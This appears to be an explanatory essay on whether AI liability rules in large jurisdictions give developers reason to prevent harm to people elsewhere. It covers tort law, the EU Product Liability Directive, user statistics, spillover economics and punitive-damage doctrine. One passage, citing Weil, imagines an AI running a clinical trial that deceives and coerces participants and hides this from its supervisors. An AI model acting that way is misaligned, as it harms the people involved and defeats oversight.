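# Whether liability incentives for AI safety reach harms outside large jurisdictions

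## What liability is meant to do and who it leaves out

Liability for AI harm determines when a person injured by an AI system can make someone else pay. Researchers and legislators often propose it to make AI developers careful, since a company that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent it. The large jurisdictions, chiefly the United States, the European Union and China, have markets and courts so big that a leading developer cannot ignore a judgment there. Probably more than half of AI users live elsewhere, and what liability does for them depends on whether the pressure those courts put on developers also protects people who cannot apply it themselves.

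### How a tort claim works

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim money from the wrongdoer. The most common is negligence. Suppose a clinic uses an AI symptom checker on a man with chest pain. The program rates him as low-risk, the clinic sends him home, and he has a heart attack that night. To win against the developer, he has to show that it owed him a duty of care, meaning that it had to consider the safety of patients like him. He also has to show that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, perhaps because it didn't test the tool on patients of his age before releasing it. He then has to prove causation, which means showing that proper testing would have changed the program's answer and that doctors would have treated him in time. Finally, he must have suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates. If he proves all this,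 the court sets damages, a sum intended to put him where he would have been without the wrong. In some countries, above all the United States, a court can add punitive damages, which are extra money meant to punish and deter the defendant.

Breach and causation are the hard parts to prove against an AI developer. The records of what the developer tested and what it knew are on its own servers. An outsider may also be unable to tell which engineering choice led to a bad answer.

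Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove breach, and the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable care. Many legal systems have long applied this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives. Product liability is a separate set of rules for defective products. The defect may be in how one item was made, in the design of the whole line or in missing warnings. In the EU, product liability is a form of strict liability, so the claimant has to prove the defect but not carelessness. American states also call it strict liability, but in design and warning cases many of their courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry.

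### Liability as an incentive

Compensation deals with losses that have already happened, but economists are at least as interested in how the prospect of paying affects a company's behavior beforehand. Suppose a round of testing and repair costs a company $2 million and would prevent $10 million of harm to strangers. Skipping the work saves the company $2 million if it pays for none of the harm, but loses it $8 million if it pays for all of it. The liability incentive is the reason a company has to prevent harm because it expects to pay for the harm it causes. Its strength depends on the claim rate, which is the share of harm, by value, that the company ends up paying for. At a claim rate of one tenth, the work would save the company only $1 million in payments, less than the $2 million it costs, so a company that considered only its profits would not do it.

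A developer's incentive to take precautions also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, it can stop once it has done what a court would consider reasonable. Strict liability gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would otherwise pay for, even one that no judge would have thought to require.

An alignment incentive would be a reason to build models that do not cause harm in the first place. Liability provides only part of that incentive, because developers pay for harmful outcomes and not for any property of the model. A developer can lower its expected liability costs by training the model better, but also by putting a filter in front of a badly behaved model, withdrawing a feature from the one market where people sue, or shifting the risk to its customers by contract.

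Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, counts liability damages, fines and legal protections among the tools by which governance creates incentives. His own proposal would protect developers from tort claims over misuse by their customers if they opted in to oversight by private bodies. Government would authorise these bodies, which would check that the developers met a heightened standard of care. The safeguards Ball wants a governance system to encourage include research on alignment and control, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) and monitoring for illicit requests. He argues that only the developer of a frontier model can take the main responsibility for such work. Protection from tort claims has value to a developer only if it fears being sued. It would also disadvantage people who had no part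 in the bargain, since it would apply equally against a foreigner who sued in an American court under American law.

### What the law already covers

The United States has no general federal statute on tort liability for AI. Claimants sue AI companies for ordinary negligence and product liability under state tort law, much of which judges make case by case. Whether software counts as a "product" is unsettled in many states. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. China's Civil Code also includes both fault-based and product liability.

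The EU settled whether product liability covers software when it updated its 1985 rules in 2024 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the new Product Liability Directive covers AI and other software, makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault, and lets claimants recover for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. Courts must also be able to order companies to present disclosed evidence in an understandable form, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith of how member states are putting the Directive into national law. Courts may presume a defect, or the causal link, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

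The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026 (the EU corrected the date from 9 December). In about August 2026, by Reed Smith's count, only three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished the national legislation that the Directive requires. Twelve more had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to adopt theirs in the autumn, so more states have probably finished since. Five, including Spain and Portugal, had taken no known steps. A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so where a state is late, an injured person has to rely on the older national rules.

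The Directive leaves gaps even where it is in force. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. The Directive also leaves out harm during development, because it applies to products on the market. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, writes that recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing and before any commercial release, have revived the argument over who should answer for them. A separate AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the European Commission, which proposed it in 2022, withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new liability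 rules, and one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. The centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, is enough.

These rules were not written for people outside the jurisdictions that adopted them. In the Directive, "placing on the market" refers to the EU market, so the Directive does not cover a tool that a company supplies only in Kenya or Indonesia.

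### Where the users live

Microsoft estimates each quarter what share of working-age people use AI. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports the estimates for the second quarter of 2026 as 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North, 16.2% in the Global South and 33.0% in the United States. These figures imply that roughly 68% of users are in the Global South. If *s* is the South's share of the world's working-age people, then 28.8 × (1 − *s*) + 16.2 × *s* = 18.8, so *s* is about 0.79 and the South's share of users is 0.79 × 16.2 ÷ 18.8, or about 0.68.

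Microsoft's South probably includes China, so its share of users is not the share outside the large jurisdictions. China has a little under a fifth of the world's working-age people. If they use AI at the Southern average, they make up about 16% of all users, and the rest of the South still has about half. Users in Japan, South Korea, Britain, Canada and other rich countries outside the EU also live outside the large jurisdictions. The premise therefore still holds, though China could narrow the margin a good deal. If Chinese use were twice the Southern average, the share of users outside all three large jurisdictions would be near half.

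The comparison is simpler for ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. The marketing firm First Page Sage estimates that in October 2026 the United States accounted for 18.0% of visits, India for 10.4% and Brazil for 5.8%, as reported on a vendor's blog (Airefs, 2026). France, Germany and Spain together accounted for 8.1%. For the United States and the EU to reach half of all visits, the other 24 EU members, none of them in the top ten, would have to supply nearly another quarter, which seems unlikely. But the estimate is rough. The same firm put India at 16.5% a month earlier, and that drop is too large to reflect a real change in audience.

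OpenAI's own statements put India higher. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reported 100 million weekly users there in February 2026, out of about 800 million worldwide. In November the head of OpenAI's Indian business said that India now ranked first and that its audience had doubled since January, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) noted that he gave no total. If January's figure was close to February's, India has around 200 million weekly users, or one in six of the 1.2 billion that OpenAI announced in September. Rankings by users and by web visits can differ and both be right, since some people visit far more often than others.

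Chatbot use is also growing faster outside the large jurisdictions, at least in relative terms. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds the fastest relative growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score lower on the UN's Human Development Index. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose most in the ranking of use per person in the second quarter of 2026. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) uses web traffic to study the member countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. It finds that usage more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye during 2025, and rose from 36% to 63% of the population in Singapore.

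OpenAI describes the gap in AI use between countries as closing, while Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening. These descriptions are compatible because a gap can grow in percentage points while the ratio between the two rates falls. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put first-quarter use at 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. The gap grew from 12.1 percentage points to 12.6 in the second quarter, but the ratio hardly changed and, if anything, fell slightly.

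All these counts have two limits. First, people outside large jurisdictions are not necessarily poor or without a working court. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) found that a little over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, and most of the rest came from rich countries. A Canadian or Japanese user has good courts at home but may still have trouble with a company in California. Second, the counts measure people, while the claim rate measures harm by value. Airefs reports that paid subscriptions are growing mainly in wealthier English-speaking countries, while most new users elsewhere choose the free tier or the cheapest plan. Courts also tend to value an injury partly by lost earnings. A developer could therefore have most of its users outside the large jurisdictions and still face most of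 its potential liability inside them.

### People who are affected but are not users

Usage figures leave out everyone affected by somebody else's decision to use AI, such as the man with chest pain whose clinic used the symptom checker. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke gives real cases of this kind. Cancer detection programs trained on data from rich countries misdiagnose patients across the Global South, and European border authorities use AI to judge whether asylum seekers are credible, which risks sending people back into danger. Bystanders can also be harmed by what a user does with a model, as plaintiffs allege in their suits against OpenAI over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

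Workers are another group. Some label violent or sexual material so that a model can learn to recognise it, often working for a contractor in a low-wage country rather than directly for the developer. Others lose a job or an interview because of an employer's screening software. Unlike users, these people have usually not accepted the developer's terms of use, which can help their legal position.

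### Four meanings of "cannot sue"

If the man with chest pain lives in Nairobi and the developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, his lawsuit would be a cross-border claim, meaning that the injury happened in one country and the company responsible is based in another. Saying that he "cannot sue" could mean any of four things.

An injured person may have no legal claim because the law that governs the dispute does not cover their kind of loss or does not treat software as a product. This can also happen inside a large jurisdiction. A Belgian whose AI agent empties a savings account cannot recover the money under the Product Liability Directive, because the loss is purely financial.

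Someone harmed in Kenya may have a right but no court that will hear the case. A Kenyan court may lack jurisdiction over a company with no presence in Kenya, and a California judge may decide that Kenya is the better place for the trial.

A Kenyan patient may be able to sue but unable to afford it. He needs two experts, a cardiologist and someone who can explain how the model works, and the second charges much the same whether the patient is Kenyan or American. If damages are based on earnings, his may be a small fraction of an American's. His claim can therefore be worth less than it costs to prove, even if a San Francisco lawyer would take the same claim from an American for a share of the award.

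Or he may win in Kenya but be unable to collect there because the company keeps no money or property in the country. He would then have to bring a second case asking an American court to enforce the Kenyan judgment.

The developer pays nothing in any of these situations, but each needs a different remedy. A better product liability statute in Kenya would help people who lack a legal right to compensation, but it would not help them collect. A treaty on enforcing judgments would not help someone who could not afford to obtain a judgment. The obstacles also compound, so if half of the people who reached each of the four got past it, only one in sixteen injured people would receive any money.

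## The view that lawsuits in large markets make AI safer everywhere

A patient in Nairobi who could never collect damages from a Californian developer may still be safer because people in California can. Developers train a large model once, at great expense, and sell access to it in most of the world. If fear of American or European lawsuits leads a developer to test its medical model on more older patients, and to retrain it when the tests go badly, clinics in Nairobi get the retrained model too. Spillover is the protection that people in one country get from safety measures a company adopted because of lawsuits or rules in another. If there is enough spillover, the obstacles to collecting damages still matter a great deal for the Nairobi patient's compensation but much less for his safety.

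### Where the argument comes from

Scholars have developed this argument mainly for regulation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It is de facto when companies sell the EU-compliant version elsewhere because one version is cheaper than two, and de jure when other countries copy the law. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists five conditions for the effect. One is that the product is hard to divide, since otherwise a company could run one product line for the EU and another for everyone else.

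Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected a de facto effect for parts of the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. The EU accounted for 5 to 20% of worldwide AI spending by their figures, and a few multinationals dominated the industry. Making separate versions of an AI system can also be expensive, because a developer may have to change something basic early in development and then maintain both systems.

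Siegmann and Anderljung were much less sure about liability, on which they thought "no conclusive statement" was possible. Researchers have struggled to show that companies change their decisions in response to liability rules. A developer far removed from the end user may also have few cheap ways to prevent harm, and might instead buy insurance, raise its prices or push the risk onto customers by contract. They thought spillover from liability would be more likely if the company responded early in development, for example in how it trains a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products), or if its response consisted mostly of fixed costs, such as the cost of setting up a system to monitor a product after release.

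Bolder statements make slightly different claims. Kahn (2022), *The EU is crafting liability laws for A.I. products that cause injuries*, ran under a headline warning that "the whole world better pay attention", which is a claim about the law's importance rather than anyone's safety. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil, one of the strongest advocates of AI liability, writes that a developer under strict liability "faces the same fundamental incentive everywhere". He is comparing American states, in reply to a critic who feared a patchwork of state laws, and does not argue that American liability would protect people in other countries, such as Kenya.

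The best case for the view therefore combines an economic model of liability with the technical claim that developers can't easily make an AI model safer for only some countries.

### The company's optimum and society's

Let *x* be what a company spends on safety in a year and *H(x)* the harm its products still cause at that level of spending. Society is best off when *x* + *H(x)* is lowest, but the company tries to minimize *x* + *c* × *H(x)*, where *c* is its claim rate. If each extra dollar prevents less harm than the one before, the best level of spending for society is where the last dollar prevents $1 of harm. The company stops when the last dollar prevents 1/*c* dollars of harm, which is $2 at a claim rate of 50% and $10 at 10%. At the 10% rate, it therefore skips every measure that would prevent between $1 and $10 of harm per dollar spent.

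This simple version assumes strict liability, the same claim rate for all kinds of harm, and a company that knows its risks and cares only about money. The last assumption may overstate how much liability affects companies. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a count of at least 798 court claims under the EU's old product liability rules between 2000 and 2016, which is fewer than 50 recorded claims a year across the EU. The count omits some claims, and parties settled others privately, but a company could reasonably have ignored a threat of that size.

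The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability alone may not induce enough care, partly because those who cause harm may escape suit. Victims may be so scattered that none finds it worthwhile to sue, the harm may take years to appear, or nobody may be able to tell who caused it. A company can escape suit even more easily when a border separates it from the victim.

### An illustrative example

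In this invented example, a developer's model causes 1,000 incidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm. The large market has 200 of these incidents and a claim rate of 50%, so the developer expects to pay $100 million there. The other 800 happen elsewhere, where the claim rate is 1%, and cost it another $8 million. In total, it expects to pay $108 million for $1,000 million of harm, an overall claim rate of 10.8%.

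Now suppose a safety measure would halve the number of incidents wherever the company applies it. Worldwide, it would be worth $500 million a year to society and $54 million to the company, and it costs $40 million. If the company has to apply it everywhere or nowhere, it will apply it everywhere and come out $14 million ahead. The view is most persuasive in this case, because lawsuits would have prevented $400 million of harm in countries where victims were collecting only $8 million in total.

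But suppose the company can also build a version for the large market alone, at a cost of $8 million.

| Option (millions of dollars a year) | Cost of measure | Payouts | Company's total | Remaining harm | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 108 | 108 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Large market only | 8 | 58 | 66 | 900 | 908 |
| Worldwide | 40 | 54 | 94 | 500 | 540 |

The second option is cheapest for the company, but the third is cheapest for society. Extending the measure to the rest of the world would cost the company another $32 million and save it only $4 million in payouts, even though it would prevent $400 million of harm. The company would choose the worldwide version only if the local one cost more than $36 million, which is nine-tenths of the cost of the worldwide version. Spillover therefore depends on how much it costs a company to confine a safety measure to one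 market.

An extra cost like the $32 million is realistic for some safety measures, even though copying software costs almost nothing, because they cost money each time someone uses the product. A filter that checks every answer needs computing power for every answer, and a human review team needs more staff as it covers more languages. A cautious model may also refuse requests that customers would have paid for. Other measures are nearly free to extend, such as a better-trained model that is just as useful as the old one. Measures that sit outside the model are the easiest to switch on by country. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought spillover less likely where a developer responds by changing the interface of a foundation model, or where only the companies that deploy it respond. Companies have the most to gain from confining these measures to certain countries, but how often they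 do so is an empirical question.

Making the law tougher in the large market doesn't necessarily help people outside it. If the claim rate there rose from 50% to 100%, the company would be willing to pay up to $104 million for an all-or-nothing measure, instead of $54 million, and people abroad would benefit. But if the company can adopt the measure in some markets and not others, extending it abroad would still save $4 million, because that saving depends only on what victims abroad can collect.

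Spillover also fails for faults that rarely appear in the large market. Suppose the model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili but not in English, and that this accounts for all 800 incidents elsewhere. Halving those incidents would save the company $4 million, so it would not pay for a $5 million repair. American lawsuits over English-language answers would not change that decision.

### Multiplying damages

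If a company pays for only some of the harm it does, a court could in principle make up the difference by charging it more when it does pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The standard formula divides the harm by the probability that a court will hold the company liable. Under this formula, a company that pays for one injury in four would pay four times the harm, one part as compensation and three as punitive damages.

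This reasoning applies if a company often escapes liability, even if it did not behave wickedly. Calandrillo (2012) uses the same economic approach to criticise American courts for requiring morally reprehensible conduct before they award punitive damages, and for capping the awards at about ten times the actual loss.

In the example, the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.108, or about 9.3. A victim who lost $1 million and won in court would receive that sum plus about $8.3 million in punitive damages, and the company's total payouts would rise to $1,000 million, equal to the harm. But the company would pay about $926 million for the $200 million of harm it did in the large market and only $74 million for the $800 million it did in the rest of the world. Extending the safety measure abroad would save it about $37 million, up from $4 million. That just covers the $32 million cost, but if the cost were $40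 million, the company would again leave out the rest of the world.

Even this small improvement requires courts everywhere to apply the multiplier, but most legal systems outside the United States rarely or never award punitive damages. If only courts in the large market multiply their awards, and only for local victims, extending the measure still saves the company $4 million. Higher damages for harming Americans give the company no added reason to protect Kenyans unless the same precaution protects both.

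A court could fix this in two ways. It could multiply damages by 2 for victims in the large market and by 100 for victims elsewhere, so that the eight out of 800 foreign victims who succeeded would collect $100 million each. Or, when a local victim sued, the court could add a charge for the harm the company had done abroad, so that the company would pay less if it hurt fewer foreigners.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

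Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages to address another way developers can escape liability. A developer whose model kills a million people will go bankrupt long before it has paid for the harm, and after a bad enough catastrophe there may be no courts left. The expected payout for such an event is therefore far below the expected harm. Weil would make the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

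In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. If a jury found that deploying this system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

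In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil explains that he would also assign more of the punitive damages to cases where precautions against the actual harm would have reduced the risk of catastrophe too. Otherwise, developers might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the larger danger. He would require developers to carry liability insurance so that an insurer who isn't enthusiastic about the product would have a say in whether to release it.

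Unlike ordinary damages, this proposal accounts for risks to people outside the large jurisdictions without requiring them to sue. A $1 trillion catastrophe would probably hurt people in many countries, and under Weil's formula, a lawsuit by a hundred Americans in a drug trial could make the developer pay for the risk to everyone. Precautions against catastrophe are also hard to confine to one jurisdiction. A model that can help a terrorist build a biological weapon endangers people far from where he uses it, so a developer gains little by making it safe only in California.

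The proposal would do much less about ordinary harm. A wrong diagnosis in Nairobi usually reveals no risk of a trillion-dollar disaster, so it wouldn't increase anyone's punitive damages. The insurance requirement wouldn't fix this either, because insurers base premiums on what they expect to pay out. In the worked example, an insurer would charge for $108 million of payouts and ignore the other $892 million of harm, just as the developer does.

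In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) lists several kinds of harm and behaviour that liability handles badly. It works poorly against catastrophes that come without smaller warning incidents. It can't realistically reach diffuse harms such as election interference, or long causal chains in which one laboratory's publications lead another to rush. Governments often have immunity from suit and respond more to politics than to money. Liability also produces too little safety research, because once a company has found a technique, its rivals can use it for free. This sharing helps foreign users a little, since a method that one developer funds under threat of American lawsuits can make another country's models safer too.

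Weil's main international worry is that strong liability in one country could drive AI development to countries with weaker rules. A developer there would still be liable for injuries in the stricter country, but victims might be unable to collect if it had few assets within reach. He suggests treaties under which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that this may not be feasible. The Nairobi patient's case differs because he is in the country with weaker rules and the developer is in the stricter one, but if he won in Kenya, he would need the same kind of treaty to collect.

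### What the US Supreme Court allows

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not ordinary carelessness, and they do not base the award on the chance that a wrongdoer will escape liability. The Supreme Court has also held that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits these awards. Two of its decisions bear directly on whether an American court could make a developer pay for harm abroad.

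The first case, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), began with a car crash in Utah. State Farm refused to settle the claims against its customer Curtis Campbell for his policy limit of $50,000, told him he had nothing to fear and went to trial, where the jury awarded $185,849 against him. State Farm eventually paid, but Campbell and his wife sued it for bad faith and fraud, using evidence about its practices in many other states over 20 years. They were ultimately awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court found the punitive award unconstitutional by six votes to three. It held that a state may not punish conduct that was lawful where it occurred, and that a state generally has no legitimate interest in punishing unlawful acts outside its borders. It also held that few punitive awards above nine times compensation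 will survive, and that when compensation is already substantial, an equal amount may be the limit.

The Utah court had used an argument much like the economists'. It relied on testimony that State Farm hid its conduct so well that at most one case in 50,000 would lead to punishment. The Supreme Court thought this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Polinsky himself had joined a brief urging the justices to overturn the award. The formula depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. Taken literally, odds of one in 50,000 would have justified damages of $50 billion for a $1 million injury.

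The second case concerned Jesse Williams, who smoked three packs of Marlboros a day for most of his life and died of lung cancer, according to Justia's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). His widow won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other smokers in Oregon whom Philip Morris had harmed. SCOTUSblog's *Court limits punitive damages* reports that the justices ruled against her five to four. *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams* (Colby, 2008) quotes the decision's rule that a state may not use punitive damages "to punish a defendant for injury that it inflicts upon nonparties". The Court reasoned that a company can't defend itself against people who aren't in the case. Philip Morris might have shown that some of those smokers knew the danger, just as an AI developer might show that some clinics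 in Nairobi had ignored its warnings.

Colby writes that punitive awards for all the harm a defendant had caused, including harm to people outside the lawsuit, had been common until then. In 2002, a California jury awarded one smoker $850,000 in compensation and $28 billion in punitive damages, and the punitive amount makes sense only as punishment for harming millions of people.

The limit on ratios is not the main obstacle in the worked example. A multiplier of 9.3 means punitive damages of about 8.3 times compensation, a single-digit ratio. That ratio might still be too high, because each victim lost $1 million, the sum that the Court called substantial in *State Farm*. But after that decision the Utah court set the Campbells' punitive damages at about $9 million, nine times their compensation, and the award stood.

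The two designs that would protect foreigners fare worse. A multiplier of 100 for victims abroad means punitive damages of 99 times compensation, far above the usual ceiling. *Williams* forbids charging a developer for foreign harm in an American victim's case, and *State Farm* also forbids it if the developer's relevant conduct took place abroad. Weil's near-miss damages conflict with the same rules. His drug trial example has a ratio of 200 to 1, and nearly all of the trillion dollars of possible harm would fall on people who aren't in the case. The Court lets judges consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff.

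Weil expects courts to resist, and notes in the AXRP interview that they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell either. He puts more hope in legislation, which could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and would give developers fair notice of what they might have to pay. Notice is one of the Court's due process concerns, but a statute that provided it would still make developers pay for harm to people outside the case.

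### What defenders of the view can answer

Defenders can drop the multiplier and still argue for the spillover. Their claim depends only on precautions being hard to divide, and some of the most important ones may be, such as cleaning the training data, changing the training method or deciding not to release a dangerous model. In the example, the company would pay up to $54 million for such a measure under ordinary damages. That is much less than the $500 million it would be worth, but people abroad would get most of the benefit without suing anyone. Even so, they would be protected only as much as the company's own payouts justify, and only against faults that it has a reason to look for.

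Looking for faults in one market may itself make AI safer in others. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that if a company finds a fault while monitoring its product in the EU, an American court could conclude that the company had good reason to expect the same fault in the United States. A developer that repaired the fault in Europe and knowingly left it in place elsewhere would give evidence of recklessness to any foreign claimant who managed to get into court. Siegmann and Anderljung also speculate that this could backfire, because a company might separate its products and risk teams so that what it learned in one market did not apply to another.

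The Supreme Court's decisions also leave some room for punitive damages that reflect harm elsewhere. *State Farm* restricts punishment for out-of-state conduct, but a developer that skips its safety tests in San Francisco has arguably misbehaved in California, wherever the victims live. That limit exists to keep one state from governing another, so it would not obviously stop Congress from passing a law on harm that American companies do abroad. Under *Williams*, a jury may still consider harm to others when judging how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, and this is hard to separate from punishing the defendant for that harm. Oregon's highest court later upheld the full $79.5 million award to Williams's widow on state-law grounds, and the Supreme Court let that ruling stand in 2009.

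Colby offers a more ambitious way around *Williams*. In his reading, the Constitution prevents civil courts from punishing wrongs to the public without the protections of a criminal trial, but a charge that only makes a company bear the full cost of its activity isn't punishment, and the company may carry on as long as it pays. States could therefore create a separate category of damages for deterrence, without condemning the defendant. Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, likewise argues that the focus on proportion has led courts and scholars to overlook an approach that would make companies bear the cost of widespread harm. Colby acknowledges that several other scholars think *Williams* rules such damages out. Even if Colby is right, a state legislature would have to decide to burden its own companies for the benefit of people who can't vote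 there.

The most direct answer is to make foreign victims parties to the case, so that a court can compensate them for their own injuries and does not need to count injuries to people outside the case. Not all of them would have to win. In the worked example, extending the safety measure abroad costs $32 million and would prevent $400 million of harm, so the company would extend it once the claim rate outside the large market passed 8%. That is eight times the assumed rate of 1%, but far below the 50% that victims in the large market collect.

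## Three views on what to do for victims who cannot sue

A developer that pays for 1% of the harm it does abroad has little incentive to prevent the rest, and people disagree about who should provide that incentive. Some want foreign victims to sue in the company's home court, in the country or state where the company is based. Others think a claim belongs in the place of harm, the country where the victim was injured, under that country's law. A third group would rely mainly on regulators and other public bodies.

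The choice of court does not settle which law applies, because a court can apply another country's law. A San Francisco judge can try the Nairobi patient's claim under Kenyan law. Choice-of-law rules decide which law the court uses, and in the EU they normally select that of the country where the damage occurred. The patient would get American procedure, including the power to demand the developer's test records, but Kenyan law would decide whether the developer had done wrong and, in many legal systems, how much his injury was worth. That could greatly affect incentives. In the earlier example, the developer extended its safety measure abroad once it paid for 8% of the harm there. If Kenyan damages covered only a quarter of the real loss, people who had suffered 32% of the harm would have to win before the developer did the same.

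### The case for the company's home court

Supporters of home courts argue that victims should be able to sue where the developer makes its safety decisions. People in San Francisco chose how many older patients to test the symptom checker on, picked the training data, read the test results and set the release date. In their view, a Californian court that hears the case is judging what a Californian company did in California, even though the heart attack happened in Kenya. The engineers and documents are also in California, as is the company's money, so a patient who wins can collect without a second lawsuit.

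Supporters also appeal to equal treatment. If the same model makes the same mistake about a man in Oakland and a man in Nairobi, but only the man in Oakland can recover damages, the developer saves money by taking more care with Americans than with Kenyans. Supporters think this is unjust whatever it does to incentives.

The United States has tried a version of the idea. The Alien Tort Statute, passed in 1789, lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law, and from 1980 human rights lawyers used it against abuses committed abroad. The Supreme Court has narrowed it several times. In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), people trafficked from Mali as children to work on cocoa plantations in Côte d'Ivoire sued two American companies that bought the cocoa. The Court held that general corporate decision-making in the United States was not enough to bring the abuse within the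 statute. The argument about decisions made in San Francisco is uncomfortably similar to the one the Court rejected. But the statute never covered ordinary carelessness, so the ruling does not prevent the Nairobi patient from suing under state tort law.

### The UN treaty talks

Campaigners for home courts have put much of their effort into a treaty. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *UN binding treaty*, the UN Human Rights Council began work in June 2014 on a legally binding instrument for transnational corporations and other businesses. The draft has separate articles on legal liability, jurisdiction and applicable law, and the Centre lists all three on the agenda of a June 2025 consultation. A 2021 draft would have let victims sue either where the abuse happened or where the company was based, and ask the court to apply the law of either country. Under that draft, courts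 were also to avoid using forum non conveniens, the rule that lets a court with jurisdiction decline a case because a court elsewhere is better placed to hear it.

The twelfth round of UN treaty talks on business and human rights opened in Geneva on 12 October 2026. That day, two Austrian campaign groups urged their government to take an active part (APA-OTS, *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten*, 2026). In Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*, a campaigner said they could "see a strong Binding Treaty on the horizon". The group also complained in that release that corporate lobbyists attend the talks as non-governmental organisations. International Service for Human Rights (2026), in a joint statement with five other groups, called binding rules one of the strongest ways to make businesses respect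 human rights.

CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development agencies that supports the process, was more guarded. It welcomed that year's consultations but thought governments had still not dealt properly with access to justice and remedy, the issues that matter most to someone who cannot sue. Twelve years in, it wants the next draft to put substance before speed, and it considers the EU's engagement crucial.

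A finished treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. In 2014 the United States voted against opening the talks, and a treaty without US participation would leave the rules of Californian courts as they are. It could still help someone injured by a French or Brazilian company. Campaigners themselves have asked whether it would do much about technology companies, at an event the Centre called *Beyond self-regulation*.

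### The EU directive and its liability rule

The EU went further than the UN. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their supply chains, and to prevent or end what they find. The original text also had a common rule on civil liability, since removed. Under that rule, a company that intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end such harm would have had to compensate the people injured as a result. They would have had at least five years to sue, and could have authorised a trade union or campaign group to sue for them.

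One clause required member states to apply the liability rule even where the law of a non-EU country would otherwise have governed the claim. A worker in Kenya, for example, could have sued a German company in Germany and relied on a European standard of care.

The European Parliament and the member states removed both the common rule and that clause in an amending directive adopted in February 2026, as part of a drive to reduce burdens on business. They also limited the duties to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion of turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover inside the EU. Companies have until July 2029 to comply. Victims must still be able to get full compensation where national law makes a company liable, as French law has since 2017. In a member state without such a law, the Kenyan worker will usually have to rely on Kenyan law.

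The EU kept enforcement by national authorities, which can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Even this enforcement depends on guidance that the EU has been slow to write, judging by the appeal in Business and Human Rights Centre's *BHR practitioners, lawyers and academics call on EU to avoid further delays*.

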